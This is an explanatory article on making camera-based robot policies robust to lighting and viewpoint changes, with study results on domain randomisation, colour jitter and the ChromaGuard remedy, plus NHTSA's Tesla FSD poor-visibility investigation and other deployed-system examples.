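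Geometry can explain why a few centimetres of table height matter so much. Suppose the camera looks down at 45 degrees and the real table is 1 cm higher than the simulated one. The cup then appears where a cup 1 cm further away would appear in simulation. A network that learned to match each place in the image to one fixed place on the table will reach 1 cm too far and 1 cm too low. If the table height varies in training, that match no longer works, and the network has to use other cues, such as the gap between the gripper and the cup. These cues remain useful when the real table or camera is slightly out of place.

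A single outside camera makes this problem worse because it gives little direct information about distance. Fei and colleagues tested the same base model with and without a wrist camera. Moving the outside camera lowered its score by 78.5 points without the wrist view and by 37.4 points with it. Spatial variety might therefore matter less on the many robots that have wrist cameras. Jin and colleagues chose one camera for simplicity and tested only one base model.

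### Raising success and preventing losses

The real tests never deliberately moved the camera or changed the height of the table, so varying them in training must have helped in some other way, which the results in the unchanged scene show. The next table pools the trials of all five tasks. Its last three columns show the share of a model's success rate in the unchanged scene that remained after each change, so a model that falls from 40% to 20% keeps half.

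| Varied in training | Success in unchanged scene | Kept on new surfaces | Kept under new light | Kept among distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| Distractors | 13% | 48% | 67% | 67% |
| Light | 22% | 49% | 79% | 29% |
| Background | 23% | 73% | 71% | 33% |
| Camera position | 34% | 49% | 76% | 37% |
| Table height | 42% | 58% | 77% | 37% |
| All five | 51% | 74% | 88% | 50% |

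Varying the camera or the table during training roughly tripled success in the unchanged scene, but did little to reduce the share of that success lost when something changed. Varying the background or the distractors helped much less in the unchanged scene, but each reduced the share lost when that same feature changed. The model trained with varied backgrounds kept 73% of its success on new table surfaces, compared with 48% for the model trained without variety. Some of these percentages are based on few successes, only 14 for the model trained without variety, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

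On this interpretation, varying the spatial factors mostly improved transfer from the simulator to the real robot, while varying the appearance factors made the robot more robust to a new tablecloth or a crowded table. Both effects raise the average success rate, but better transfer raises it more when a model starts at 12%.

Jin and colleagues note that new lighting did the least damage of all their changes. Even the model trained without variety kept 71% of its success under new lamps. Their three lamps were evidently a mild test, so even perfect protection against light couldn't raise the average much.

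Because the real trials changed one thing at a time, they also don't show what happens when several things change at once. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in simulation under combined changes. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one kind of change to 2.9 with three. They then trained PI-0.5 further on combinations chosen from its own failures, which raised its score under one such combination by 31.8 points. Training on a larger set of recordings that varied one factor at a time raised it by only 10.9.

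### A new background in every frame

So far, each demonstration kept one background, one light and one camera position throughout. Jin and colleagues also tried randomising all three for every frame. They did not change table height or distractors between frames, because a table that changed height mid-demonstration would spoil the robot's movements.

| Varied in training | Once per demonstration | In every frame | Largest gain on one task |
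|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% | 8.4 points |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% | 12.9 points |
| Light | 12.9% | 13.7% | 2.3 points |

The number of different scenes probably explains much of the gain. With one background per demonstration, 100 demonstrations contain at most 100 backgrounds, each paired with one recorded movement. A network could learn to recognise a demonstration by its background and replay the matching movement. The cup task takes 174 steps on average, so changing the background in every frame gives about 17,400 draws from the library of 11,000 textures. The network then can't use the background to predict the next movement.

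The cup trials support this. With distractors present, success rose from 3 to 23 out of 120 trials when the background changed in every frame, although the training scenes contained no distractors. The model had apparently become better at picking out the cup from its surroundings.

These results also weaken the claim that spatial variety matters more. Changing the background in every frame helped as much as changing the camera position once per demonstration, so how often a factor changes can matter as much as which factor it is. Changing the lighting more often barely helped, perhaps because the lighting test was mild and left little room for improvement.

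### Better rendering

Jin and colleagues trained the version with all five kinds of variety at three levels of rendering quality. The lowest level did not use ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light rays to produce realistic shadows and light reflected between objects. The middle level added ray tracing, and the highest traced more rays per pixel through more reflections and removed the remaining graininess.

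Average success on the real robot was 15.2% with the lowest-quality images, 30.2% with the middle level and 37.8% with the highest. Full variety with the lowest-quality images therefore did no better than varied backgrounds alone had done with the highest-quality ones. The team calls the improvement beyond the middle level marginal, but it averaged 7.6 points and was 18 points on the cup task. Alghonaim and Johns likewise found that proper lights and shadows cut their detector's errors.

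The team also trained a version with unrealistic physics, in which gravity was about 200 times too weak and surfaces had almost no friction. Success fell only to 30.1%, a much smaller loss than poor images caused. Rendering quality affects only appearance, so this experiment shows that appearance can matter a great deal, even though the study ranks it second.

### Practice in the simulator

The largest single improvement came from reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at the same simulated scene, and training then made the movements of the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt's weight was

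weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The team left out groups in which all eight attempts succeeded or all failed, because there was nothing to compare.

The model needed a different output format for this. Before practice, its success rate on the real robot was 5.6%. Practice in one plain, unchanging scene raised the rate to 33.4%, and practice in varied scenes raised it to 42.8%.

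The first of these gains involved no visual variety, yet the model's success rate fell only from 46% to 41% under new lamps. One likely reason is that a model learns from practice, but not from successful demonstrations, how to recover from small errors, including those caused by unfamiliar lighting.

Part of the gain may come from more experience, because the model practised on many more scenes than its 100 demonstrations contained. The team did not train a comparison model on an equally large number of demonstrations. Practice also seems to help mainly with the task practised. The team adapted its method from SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported score of 99.1% on LIBERO but succeeded in only 8.0% of tasks in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, coming eleventh out of 12.

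### Why light mattered more to the humanoids

Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking for VLK, the humanoid trained in scanned rooms. Varying the lighting raised its success rate from 41% to 87%, while varying the camera raised it only to 48%. Both results can be right because the two robots were failing for different reasons.

One difference is how well each robot did before anything changed. Jin's model without variety succeeded in 12% of trials in the unchanged scene and 8% under new lamps, so removing the effect of the lamps entirely would have raised its success rate by only about 4 points. The fully trained VLK policy reached its target in 99% of ordinary simulated walks in the same laboratory. If the version without variety could do nearly as well under familiar light, the changed light and camera had lowered its success rate by more than 50 points, and better training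 could recover most of that loss.

The tasks also need different precision. VLK's walk counts as a success if the robot stops within 50 cm of the target. A one-degree error in camera angle shifts the estimated position of an object one metre away by about 1.7 cm. That error is too small to matter when walking to a chair, but it can make a gripper miss a bell.

Camera alignment may be the most important difference. Wang and colleagues matched the simulated camera to the real one before training, and they ran this comparison entirely in simulation, so no unknown error remained for camera variety to cover. *VIRAL* reports adjusting the simulated camera until its images matched the real ones, and only then adding random shifts, because the camera's position differs between robots of the same model and can drift over time. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*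 (2026) describes the same order for a robot arm, with printed markers for the first measurement and small random shifts to cover the remaining error.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, gives a similar example from walking robots. Randomising the simulator's physics was not enough to get a four-legged robot from the simulator to the real world. Its engineers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

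Jin and colleagues describe no such alignment, so varying the tables and cameras may have substituted for calibration by teaching the model to tolerate an unmeasured error. If so, carefully measuring the camera's position might have achieved part of the same gain with much less effort.

The DoorMan results fit this explanation but don't test it. Xue and colleagues also aligned their camera, and they compared only materials and light. Their figures therefore show what appearance adds once the geometry is largely aligned, but not whether light matters more than camera position.

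None of this applies when the camera moves far beyond the range used in training. In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026), a policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded in 54% of attempts from that viewpoint but only 7% and 5% from two others. When trained from five viewpoints, it succeeded in 66 to 77% of attempts from each of the three. On Fei and colleagues' benchmark, the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 points under new lighting and 78.8 when the camera moved.

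The alignment explanation could be tested in a laboratory. If Jin and colleagues first calibrated their camera and table and then used stronger lamps, light should move up their ranking. If someone bent VLK's camera bracket by a few degrees and had the robot pick up a box, camera variety should move up VLK's ranking. Neither team reports such a test.

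## When robustness to light costs the ability to tell colours apart

Most of the tests so far used tasks that a robot can do without telling colours apart, so they can't show whether a robot trained on varied colours can still pick out a red object when asked. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, of Keio University in Japan, tested this directly in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (July 2026). Strong colour jitter protected a robot arm from a harmful spotlight but left it choosing between a red ball and a blue one almost at random. A small change to the jitter avoided the problem in one of their two models.

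Researchers in image recognition had already seen this trade-off. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) trained networks to give the same description to two altered copies of a photograph, then used the descriptions to classify small pictures of flowers. Accuracy was 36.5% when the copies kept their colours, but 30.0% with the usual colour jitter, which randomly shifts colours and turns some copies grey. On a set of everyday objects and animals, where colour matters less, the same jitter raised accuracy from 41.9% to 59.9%.

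### Jitter against a spotlight

Watanabe and colleagues worked mainly with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. They added a spotlight to simulated LIBERO tasks and used a search program to find the settings that disrupted the robot most. On one set of tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 81.2% of attempts in normal light, 15.4% under random spotlights and none under the worst spotlight found. The much larger OpenVLA fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on the same tasks, and its arm strayed from its usual path by an average of 15 cm. The result for random spotlights is more worrying for ordinary rooms, because those settings weren't chosen to cause failure.

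The simulator cast shadows only during evaluation, so the training images contained none. The losses therefore combine the effects of brightness, tint and unfamiliar shadows, which the team did not test separately.

As a defence, the team trained SmolVLA with strong colour jitter, widening the usual ranges for hue, saturation and brightness about as far as they could without making the images unreadable. They also varied contrast and sharpness more mildly. Saturation could drop to zero, which turns an image grey. This model, which the team calls Naive-Aug, succeeded in 78.8% of attempts under the spotlight, almost the same as its 79.4% in normal light. It had not seen shadows in training either, so shadows alone can't explain why the plain model failed.

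### What happened without colour

Watanabe and colleagues then removed all colour from the test images. The table shows success rates on three sets of LIBERO tasks in normal light.

| Tasks | Plain model, colour | Plain model, grey | Jittered model, colour | Jittered model, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| Long | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

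The jittered model did about as well without colour as with it, so it had evidently stopped using colour for these tasks. This did little harm, because LIBERO tasks seldom require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour.

The plain model's collapse is harder to interpret. It may have relied on colour to identify objects, or it may have failed simply because grey images were unlike anything in its training. The test also can't show whether the jittered model would use colour if a task required it.

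### A red ball and a blue ball

To test that, the team used a real SO-101, a six-joint arm with one camera in front and another on its wrist. Two balls, identical except for colour, lay in two of four marked positions, and the instruction told the robot which colour to take. The 240 demonstrations covered every arrangement of the balls, so a policy could succeed reliably only by matching the colour word to the right ball.

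Each model made 80 attempts in normal light and 80 under a spotlight. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages. ChromaGuard is the team's remedy.

| Training of SmolVLA | Light | Succeeded | Took the wrong ball | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Normal | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| Plain | Spotlight | 17 | 14 | 49 |
| Strong jitter | Normal | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| Strong jitter | Spotlight | 30 | 40 | 10 |
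| ChromaGuard | Normal | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| ChromaGuard | Spotlight | 71 | 2 | 7 |

In normal light, the jittered model succeeded 39 times and took the wrong ball 37 times, about the split you would expect if it were choosing at random. The plain model took the wrong ball only twice. The jittered model was better at the physical part of the task, with 4 failures of other kinds compared with 15 for the plain model.

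Testing only a simpler task would have hidden this problem and made the jitter look like a success. With a single red ball on the table, the plain model succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts in normal light and none under the spotlight. The model trained with jitter succeeded in 31 in normal light and 27 under the spotlight.

The jitter broke the condition that the right answer must not depend on what the software changes. Suppose the software rotates every hue by 120 degrees, so that the red ball turns blue and the blue ball turns green. The instruction still contains the word "red", and the recorded arm still reaches for the ball that now looks blue. Over many images with different rotations, the word "red" is paired with every colour. A network could in principle work out the original colours by comparing the two balls, because both hues shift by the same angle, but this one evidently didn't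 learn to.

The team trained SmolVLA without changing its vision encoder, the part that first processes the image. The encoder's output therefore probably still contained colour information, and only the part that generates movements had learned to ignore it.

These results apply to unusually strong jitter. The default setting in the team's software shifts hue by at most 18 degrees either way, which leaves a red ball reddish and a blue ball bluish. The team did not report how well a model trained with that milder shift tells the balls apart.

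### Varying everything except hue

ChromaGuard still varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness over wide ranges, but it does not change hue, so a red ball in a training image may be pale, dark or blurred but never blue. With this training, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of attempts in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. On the single-ball task under the spotlight, it succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, the same as the jittered model.

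With 80 attempts, the true success rate in normal light could be about 69 to 86% for the plain model, 38 to 60% for the jittered one and 88 to 98% for ChromaGuard. These intervals don't overlap, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to luck in the trials. However, they don't account for differences between training runs, and another run with the same settings might score somewhat higher or lower.

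The team also tried keeping one more property fixed, with 40 attempts for each variant in each kind of light.

| Training with fixed hue | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else varied (ChromaGuard) | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Saturation also fixed | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Contrast also fixed | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Sharpness also fixed | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Brightness also fixed | 67.5% | 60.0% |
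| Narrower ranges of brightness and saturation | 82.5% | 45.0% |

None of these models took a wrong ball in normal light, which is good evidence that the hue shifts had caused the confusion. Wide variation in brightness seems to provide most of the protection against the spotlight. Varying saturation made almost no difference, so a designer who cares about colour could probably keep saturation fixed too. Why varying sharpness helps so much against the spotlight is less clear. Glare may soften edges, or this particular training run may have turned out badly.

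### Why a coloured lamp did not undo the remedy

A coloured lamp shifts the hue of everything it lights. ChromaGuard's training images contained no such shifts, so its success under the spotlight needs an explanation.

Part of the answer is that red and blue are far apart in hue. Suppose the red ball has the same reflectance as the red block in the first section, (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and the blue ball has a reflectance of (0.2, 0.2, 0.8). Their hues are 120 degrees apart, so the red ball looks closer to blue than to red only if its hue shifts by more than 60 degrees. Under a bluish light, this happens when the ball's pixel contains more blue than red. The ball reflects four times as much red as blue, so the light must be more than four times as strong in blue as in red. The bluish lamp from the first section, (0.3, 0.4, 1.0), is only about 3.3 times as strong in blue.

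Ordinary room light makes a large shift even less likely. If the room's lamps supply 0.5 in every channel, a pure blue beam has to add more than 1.5 in blue, three times what the room supplies, before the red ball passes the halfway point. A spotlight also covers only part of the scene, and if it tints only one ball, the robot may still be able to find the right one by elimination.

The cameras' automatic white balance was on, but it probably did little against a narrow beam because it applies one correction to the whole frame, and most of the frame was still in normal light. It would help more against a lamp that tinted the whole table.

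Watanabe and colleagues tried only three lamp colours, so another colour might still defeat ChromaGuard. Under pure red light with no other lamps, the red ball's pixel is (0.8, 0, 0) and the blue ball's is (0.2, 0, 0). The two pixels have the same hue and differ only in brightness. Some of the strongly coloured lamps in the trials by Lu and colleagues may have come close to this. Watanabe and colleagues also did not test light that changes during an attempt.

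Zini and colleagues proposed another kind of jitter that includes changes in lamp colour. It scales the red, green and blue channels to imitate real lamps with colour temperatures from a warm 3,000 kelvin to a bluish 15,000, so hues shift only in ways that such lamps can cause. This raised accuracy on the small flower pictures to 42.8%, but on everyday objects it reached only 47.3%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary jitter. On larger flower pictures, ordinary jitter did slightly better, at 93.2% compared with 90.3%, perhaps because the petal shapes were clear enough to identify the flower.

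For robots, the evidence for such lamp-like jitter is weak so far. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, compared several kinds of training on simulated LIBERO tasks under changed lighting. The average success rate was 40.9% without jitter, 45.2% with lamp-like jitter and 51.3% with ordinary colour jitter. But these tasks seldom depend on colour, so we can't tell from them whether ordinary jitter made the robots worse at telling colours apart.

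### Red against pink

Red and pink have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which ChromaGuard varies. Watanabe and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a red object and a pink one, using 40 attempts per condition.

| Training of SmolVLA | Light | Succeeded | Took the wrong object | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Normal | 26 | 13 | 1 |
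| Plain | Spotlight | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Strong jitter | Normal | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Strong jitter | Spotlight | 15 | 19 | 6 |
| ChromaGuard | Normal | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| ChromaGuard | Spotlight | 29 | 11 | 0 |

ChromaGuard did best again, with success rates of 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight. In normal light, its true rate could be from about 68% to 91%, and the plain model's from about 50% to 78%, so success rates alone don't clearly separate them. They differ more clearly in wrong choices, with 3 for ChromaGuard and 13 for the plain model.

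A model trained on random saturation can still learn to tell red from pink by comparing the two, because the jitter applies the same change to the whole image. If a red object has a saturation of 0.75 and a pink one 0.45, halving both gives 0.375 and 0.225, so the red one is still more vivid.

A spotlight can make this comparison unreliable because it may light one object more than the other. Under a white beam 2.5 times as strong as normal light, a red surface of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) should measure (2.0, 0.5, 0.5), but clipping at 1.0 reduces this to (1.0, 0.5, 0.5), which is pink. That may explain some of ChromaGuard's failures under the spotlight, all 11 of which involved taking the wrong object.

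### A larger model that mixed up the colours anyway

The team repeated the red-and-blue test with PI-0.5, which has a much larger language model than SmolVLA.

| Training of PI-0.5 | Light | Succeeded | Took the wrong ball | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Normal | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| Plain | Spotlight | 15 | 23 | 42 |
| Strong jitter | Normal | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| Strong jitter | Spotlight | 38 | 37 | 5 |
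| ChromaGuard | Normal | 41 | 39 | 0 |
| ChromaGuard | Spotlight | 44 | 33 | 3 |

PI-0.5 chose almost at random even without jitter, and ChromaGuard hardly changed that. Both kinds of altered images greatly reduced the other failures under the spotlight, but the model didn't learn which ball to take from either. Even the best result, 44 successes and 33 wrong balls, could easily come from random choice.

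Watanabe and colleagues suspect that PI-0.5's earlier training is the cause. Training on altered images may have made the model ignore colour before the Keio team received it. That would fit the simulations by Liu and colleagues, in which rotating every hue barely affected the same model. Neither team tested this explanation by training a version from scratch without altered images.

Image size may also have contributed. PI-0.5 receives images of 224 × 224 pixels and SmolVLA 512 × 512, so each ball covers about a fifth as many pixels in PI-0.5's images. But a ball's colour should be visible even in a small image, so image size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

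Other studies have found that PI-0.5 sometimes links an instruction to a movement instead of an object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated test in which the robot had to take a red or a blue object after the two had swapped places. PI-0.5 went for the correct object in 70% of attempts for "red" and 35% for "blue", close to chance overall. In training, "red" had always been paired with a downward movement. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), when the requested object had swapped places with another, PI-0.5 usually reached for its old position and reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts. The model may still have been able to locate the object in the image.

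The Keio demonstrations gave the model no such shortcut, because each ball had appeared in all four positions. PI-0.5 may still have ignored the instruction and taken whichever ball was easier to reach. Asking it to choose between a ball and a cube of the same colour would help separate the two explanations. If it followed that instruction, the problem would lie with colour rather than language.

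### Other ways to keep colour

Yang and colleagues build tolerance of brightness changes into the network. Their policy, CARROT, makes eight copies of each image at different brightness levels without changing hue or saturation. It processes them with shared filters and, at each place in the image, keeps only the strongest response. If the room darkens by exactly one step, the network gets the same eight copies in a different order, so the strongest responses stay the same. They match exactly only if no pixel becomes fully black or white.

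CARROT was tested on a real arm that had to put a red beanbag in a tray or wipe a red mark off a whiteboard. For the dark condition, a dimmer lamp shining from the side replaced the ceiling lights. Each policy had ten attempts per condition.

| Policy | Beanbag, normal light | Beanbag, dim light | Red mark, normal light | Red mark, dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera policy | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
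| 3D shape only | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3D shape and colour | 9 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| CARROT | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The policy that used only 3D shape succeeded in all ten attempts at a fruit-moving task in normal light, so its poor results here confirm that these two tasks need colour. CARROT kept most of its success rate in dim light but, like ChromaGuard, it isn't designed for coloured lamps.

If the important colour belongs to something the robot doesn't handle, a designer can recolour only the objects it does handle. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, simulated a kitchen task in which a green stove light means "take the pot off" and a red one means "put the butter in the pot". A policy trained with random colours across the whole image succeeded in 25% of attempts with the green light and 19% with the red. Their system, which recoloured only selected objects, succeeded in 88% and 71%. It also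 used a different vision network, so the recolouring may not explain the whole difference. This approach can't help with the Keio task, because the robot handles the balls whose colours matter.

Another option is to change the instruction along with the object's colour. *ReShoot* started with 43 recordings of an arm picking up a red cube, generated versions with a blue cube, and replaced the colour word in the instruction to match. When both cubes lay on the table and the instruction asked for the blue one, success rose from 0 to 9 of 21 attempts.

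This doesn't prove that the robot was choosing by colour. When a red cube was the only cube present, the robot picked it up in only half of its attempts, so choosing randomly between two cubes would give a success rate of about 25%. At that rate, it would succeed in 9 or more of 21 attempts about one time in 18. Each scene contained only one cube during training, so the policy never had to choose between cubes there. Adding scenes with both cubes, and testing both instructions, would give a clearer answer.

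Some teams now check whether a repair has damaged a model's use of colour. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label-free Self-repair of Visual Fragility in World Action Models*, studied models that predict future video as well as movements. Recolouring a table and removing its texture cut one model's successes from 147 to 14 out of 150. The team trained a small add-on to make the model respond to a repainted table as it had to the original, and successes rose to 144. Correcting the image's average colour was not enough, because it barely addressed the missing texture.

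They also painted one of the task's objects red, named the new colour in the instruction, and tested whether the repair had lowered success. The model scored 92.7% before the repair and 96.0% after it. But a robot can pass this check without using colour if the object is the only one of its shape on the table. A stricter check would add a second object that differs only in colour, as the Keio team did with its two balls.

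## What robots in use show

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the lighting and counted every failure. Hardly anyone keeps such a count for robots at work, so a failure in bad light usually becomes public only when someone is required to report it. Car makers in the United States must report certain crashes involving driving software to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates when the reports form a pattern. Its investigation of Tesla is probably the most detailed public record of how a camera-based system fails in glare, fog and dust.

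### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The system relies on cameras alone to detect what is on the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras no longer have a clear view and warn the driver.

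NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury. By March 2026, when the agency closed the first stage, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

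The alleged defect is that the system warns the driver too late or not at all. It is acceptable for a system that relies on a human driver to lose sight of the road in thick fog, as long as the driver finds out in time.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and would not necessarily have prevented them. In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of vision in glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had sent out the update to the detection system or which cars had it.

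NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. This second stage covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, and includes newer model years and six more incidents that may be related. Just Auto describes an engineering analysis as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall, so the upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

In July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The answers were due on 12 August, but the agency extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026 the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

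### What glare and fog do to an image

Direct sun can clip part of a camera image to white. If a car and the road behind it both clip, the image no longer shows the car's outline, and training on images with glare cannot recover it.

Fog mixes the light from an object with light scattered by the droplets:

pixel = t × object + (1 − t) × fog

Here t is the share of the object's light that gets through, and it shrinks exponentially with distance. By a common definition, visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%. Suppose visibility is 100 metres and a dark car with a brightness of 0.2 stands against a background with a brightness of 0.5. Close up, the difference is 0.3. At 50 metres t is about 0.22, so the difference falls to 0.067, and at 100 metres it is 0.015. In an ordinary image with 256 levels of brightness, the last two differences are about 17 and 4 levels.

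A network trained on many faint outlines could therefore, in principle, find the car at 50 metres. Training on simulated fog might help with this, although training on simulated glare can't help once the pixels have clipped. But a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so a driver warned at that distance has very little time to react and brake for a stationary vehicle.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that a car can correct for by itself. Headlights can compensate for ordinary darkness and wipers can clear ordinary rain, and NHTSA notes that exposure compensation may correct for some light shining into the camera. The name "photon-counting" suggests that Tesla's network now uses values closer to the raw sensor signal. That could preserve detail that normal image processing discards, but not detail beyond the sensor's range. NHTSA has asked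 for a technical description and test results.

### The price of an early warning

A detector that warns earlier usually also gives more false warnings. The table compares two invented detector settings over 100,000 minutes of driving, assuming the cameras are badly impaired for 100 of those minutes.

| Setting | Bad minutes caught | Bad minutes missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 90%, false alarm in 1% of good minutes) | 90 | 10 | 999 |
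| Cautious (catches 60%, false alarm in 0.1% of good minutes) | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With the sensitive setting, about eleven in twelve warnings are false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. The cautious setting annoys drivers far less but misses four times as many bad minutes. A manufacturer that hears mostly complaints about needless warnings and braking has a reason to move towards the cautious setting.

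NHTSA is asking whether Tesla did so. It has asked the company to report every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Reports of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have realised that the software was performing poorly or that they had to step in.

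Drivers' expectations also matter. The agency lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. One is Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

### What the Tesla case leaves open

The investigation is good evidence that a camera system on public roads can fail in difficult light without detecting the failure. It provides no evidence about domain randomisation, because the regulator's published documents don't describe how Tesla trained its driving network, including whether it used randomised simulation.

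The July requests most relevant to this question concern the warning software. For two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, the agency asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in each, and the counts of correct and false detections. If such examples are rare, the failures would resemble those of a robot arm trained in one room. Plentiful examples would make clipped images or a cautiously set threshold more likely explanations.

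The agency has also asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would help to distinguish failures to detect the vehicle ahead from failures to detect that visibility is poor, which the crash reports do not separate. The agency has also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not establish whether radar would have helped in these nine crashes.

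Calculating a crash rate would require the distance driven with FSD in glare or fog, not just the count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars. A fair comparison would also need the same figures for human drivers in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not be enough to calculate the rate. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

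Much of what Tesla hands over may never become public, since the company can ask the agency to keep business information confidential and release a redacted copy. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two other crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the reports, and the Dutch regulator's file on the system is also sealed, so outsiders cannot check whether light played any part in those crashes.

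### A racing drone and robots indoors

Swift is an autonomous racing drone whose designers warn about changes in light. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2023, after it had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. A neural network finds the corners of the racing gates in the camera image, and a policy trained in simulation flies the drone. The team corrected the simulator with recordings from real flights, which made it more accurate for that track and hall.

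The autonomous racing drone Swift has vision that relies on the surroundings looking as they did in training, and it can fail when they don't. Human pilots can cope with lighting changes that drastically alter the look of a track. Swift's designers expected this limitation and propose training the gate detector, and the model of its errors, in more varied conditions, but they published no races under changed light to measure the problem. Swift hit a gate in four of its ten defeats, but the published breakdown doesn't connect these collisions with lighting.

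There are even fewer public records of failures by robots in homes, shops and factories. American employers must report serious injuries at work, but nobody has to report that a robot dropped a box when sunlight came through a window. The failures reported from a 24-hour shop trial by the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT in November 2026 involved obstacles and stocking shelves. Lighting could still have been a cause, because if a shadow makes a robot misjudge the edge of a shelf, the failure will be listed as a stocking error unless someone checks the images.

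A low number of reported lighting failures could mean that robots work well when lighting changes, that operators keep the light steady, or that operators record failures but not their causes.

### Defences other than randomisation

Operators can also use methods other than training. The table lists the main ones, each of which fails in a different way.

| Defence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
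| Controlled lighting | Lamps, blinds or an enclosure at every site | Daylight gets in, a lamp fails, or the robot leaves the area |
| Lidar | Extra sensor and computing | Fog and dust scatter the beam |
| Radar | Extra sensor and computing | Coarse picture, so it can confuse harmless objects with obstacles |
| Infrared depth camera | Extra sensor, usually short range | Strong sunlight; glass, shiny or very dark surfaces |
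| Event camera | Extra sensor to align and synchronise | Still or low-contrast objects; flickering lamps |
| Correcting images before the policy sees them | Computing time and another component to train | Clipped areas contain nothing to restore |
| A network designed to tolerate certain changes | A new design and new training | Changes outside the design, such as a strong tint |
| Recording on site | Staff time at every site | Light that was absent on the recording days |
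| Handing control to a person | Someone has to pay attention | The warning comes too late |

Controlled lighting suits a robot that stays in one place. It makes outside light a small part of the total. If a lamp over the bench supplies ten units of light and a window supplies between zero and one, the brightness of the image varies by no more than 10% during the day. Factory inspection systems go further with a single-colour lamp and a filter that blocks most other colours, but then the camera can't tell a red part from a green one. OpenAI's robot hand also relied on its controlled cage. None of this helps a car or a delivery robot, because its operator can't control the sunlight.

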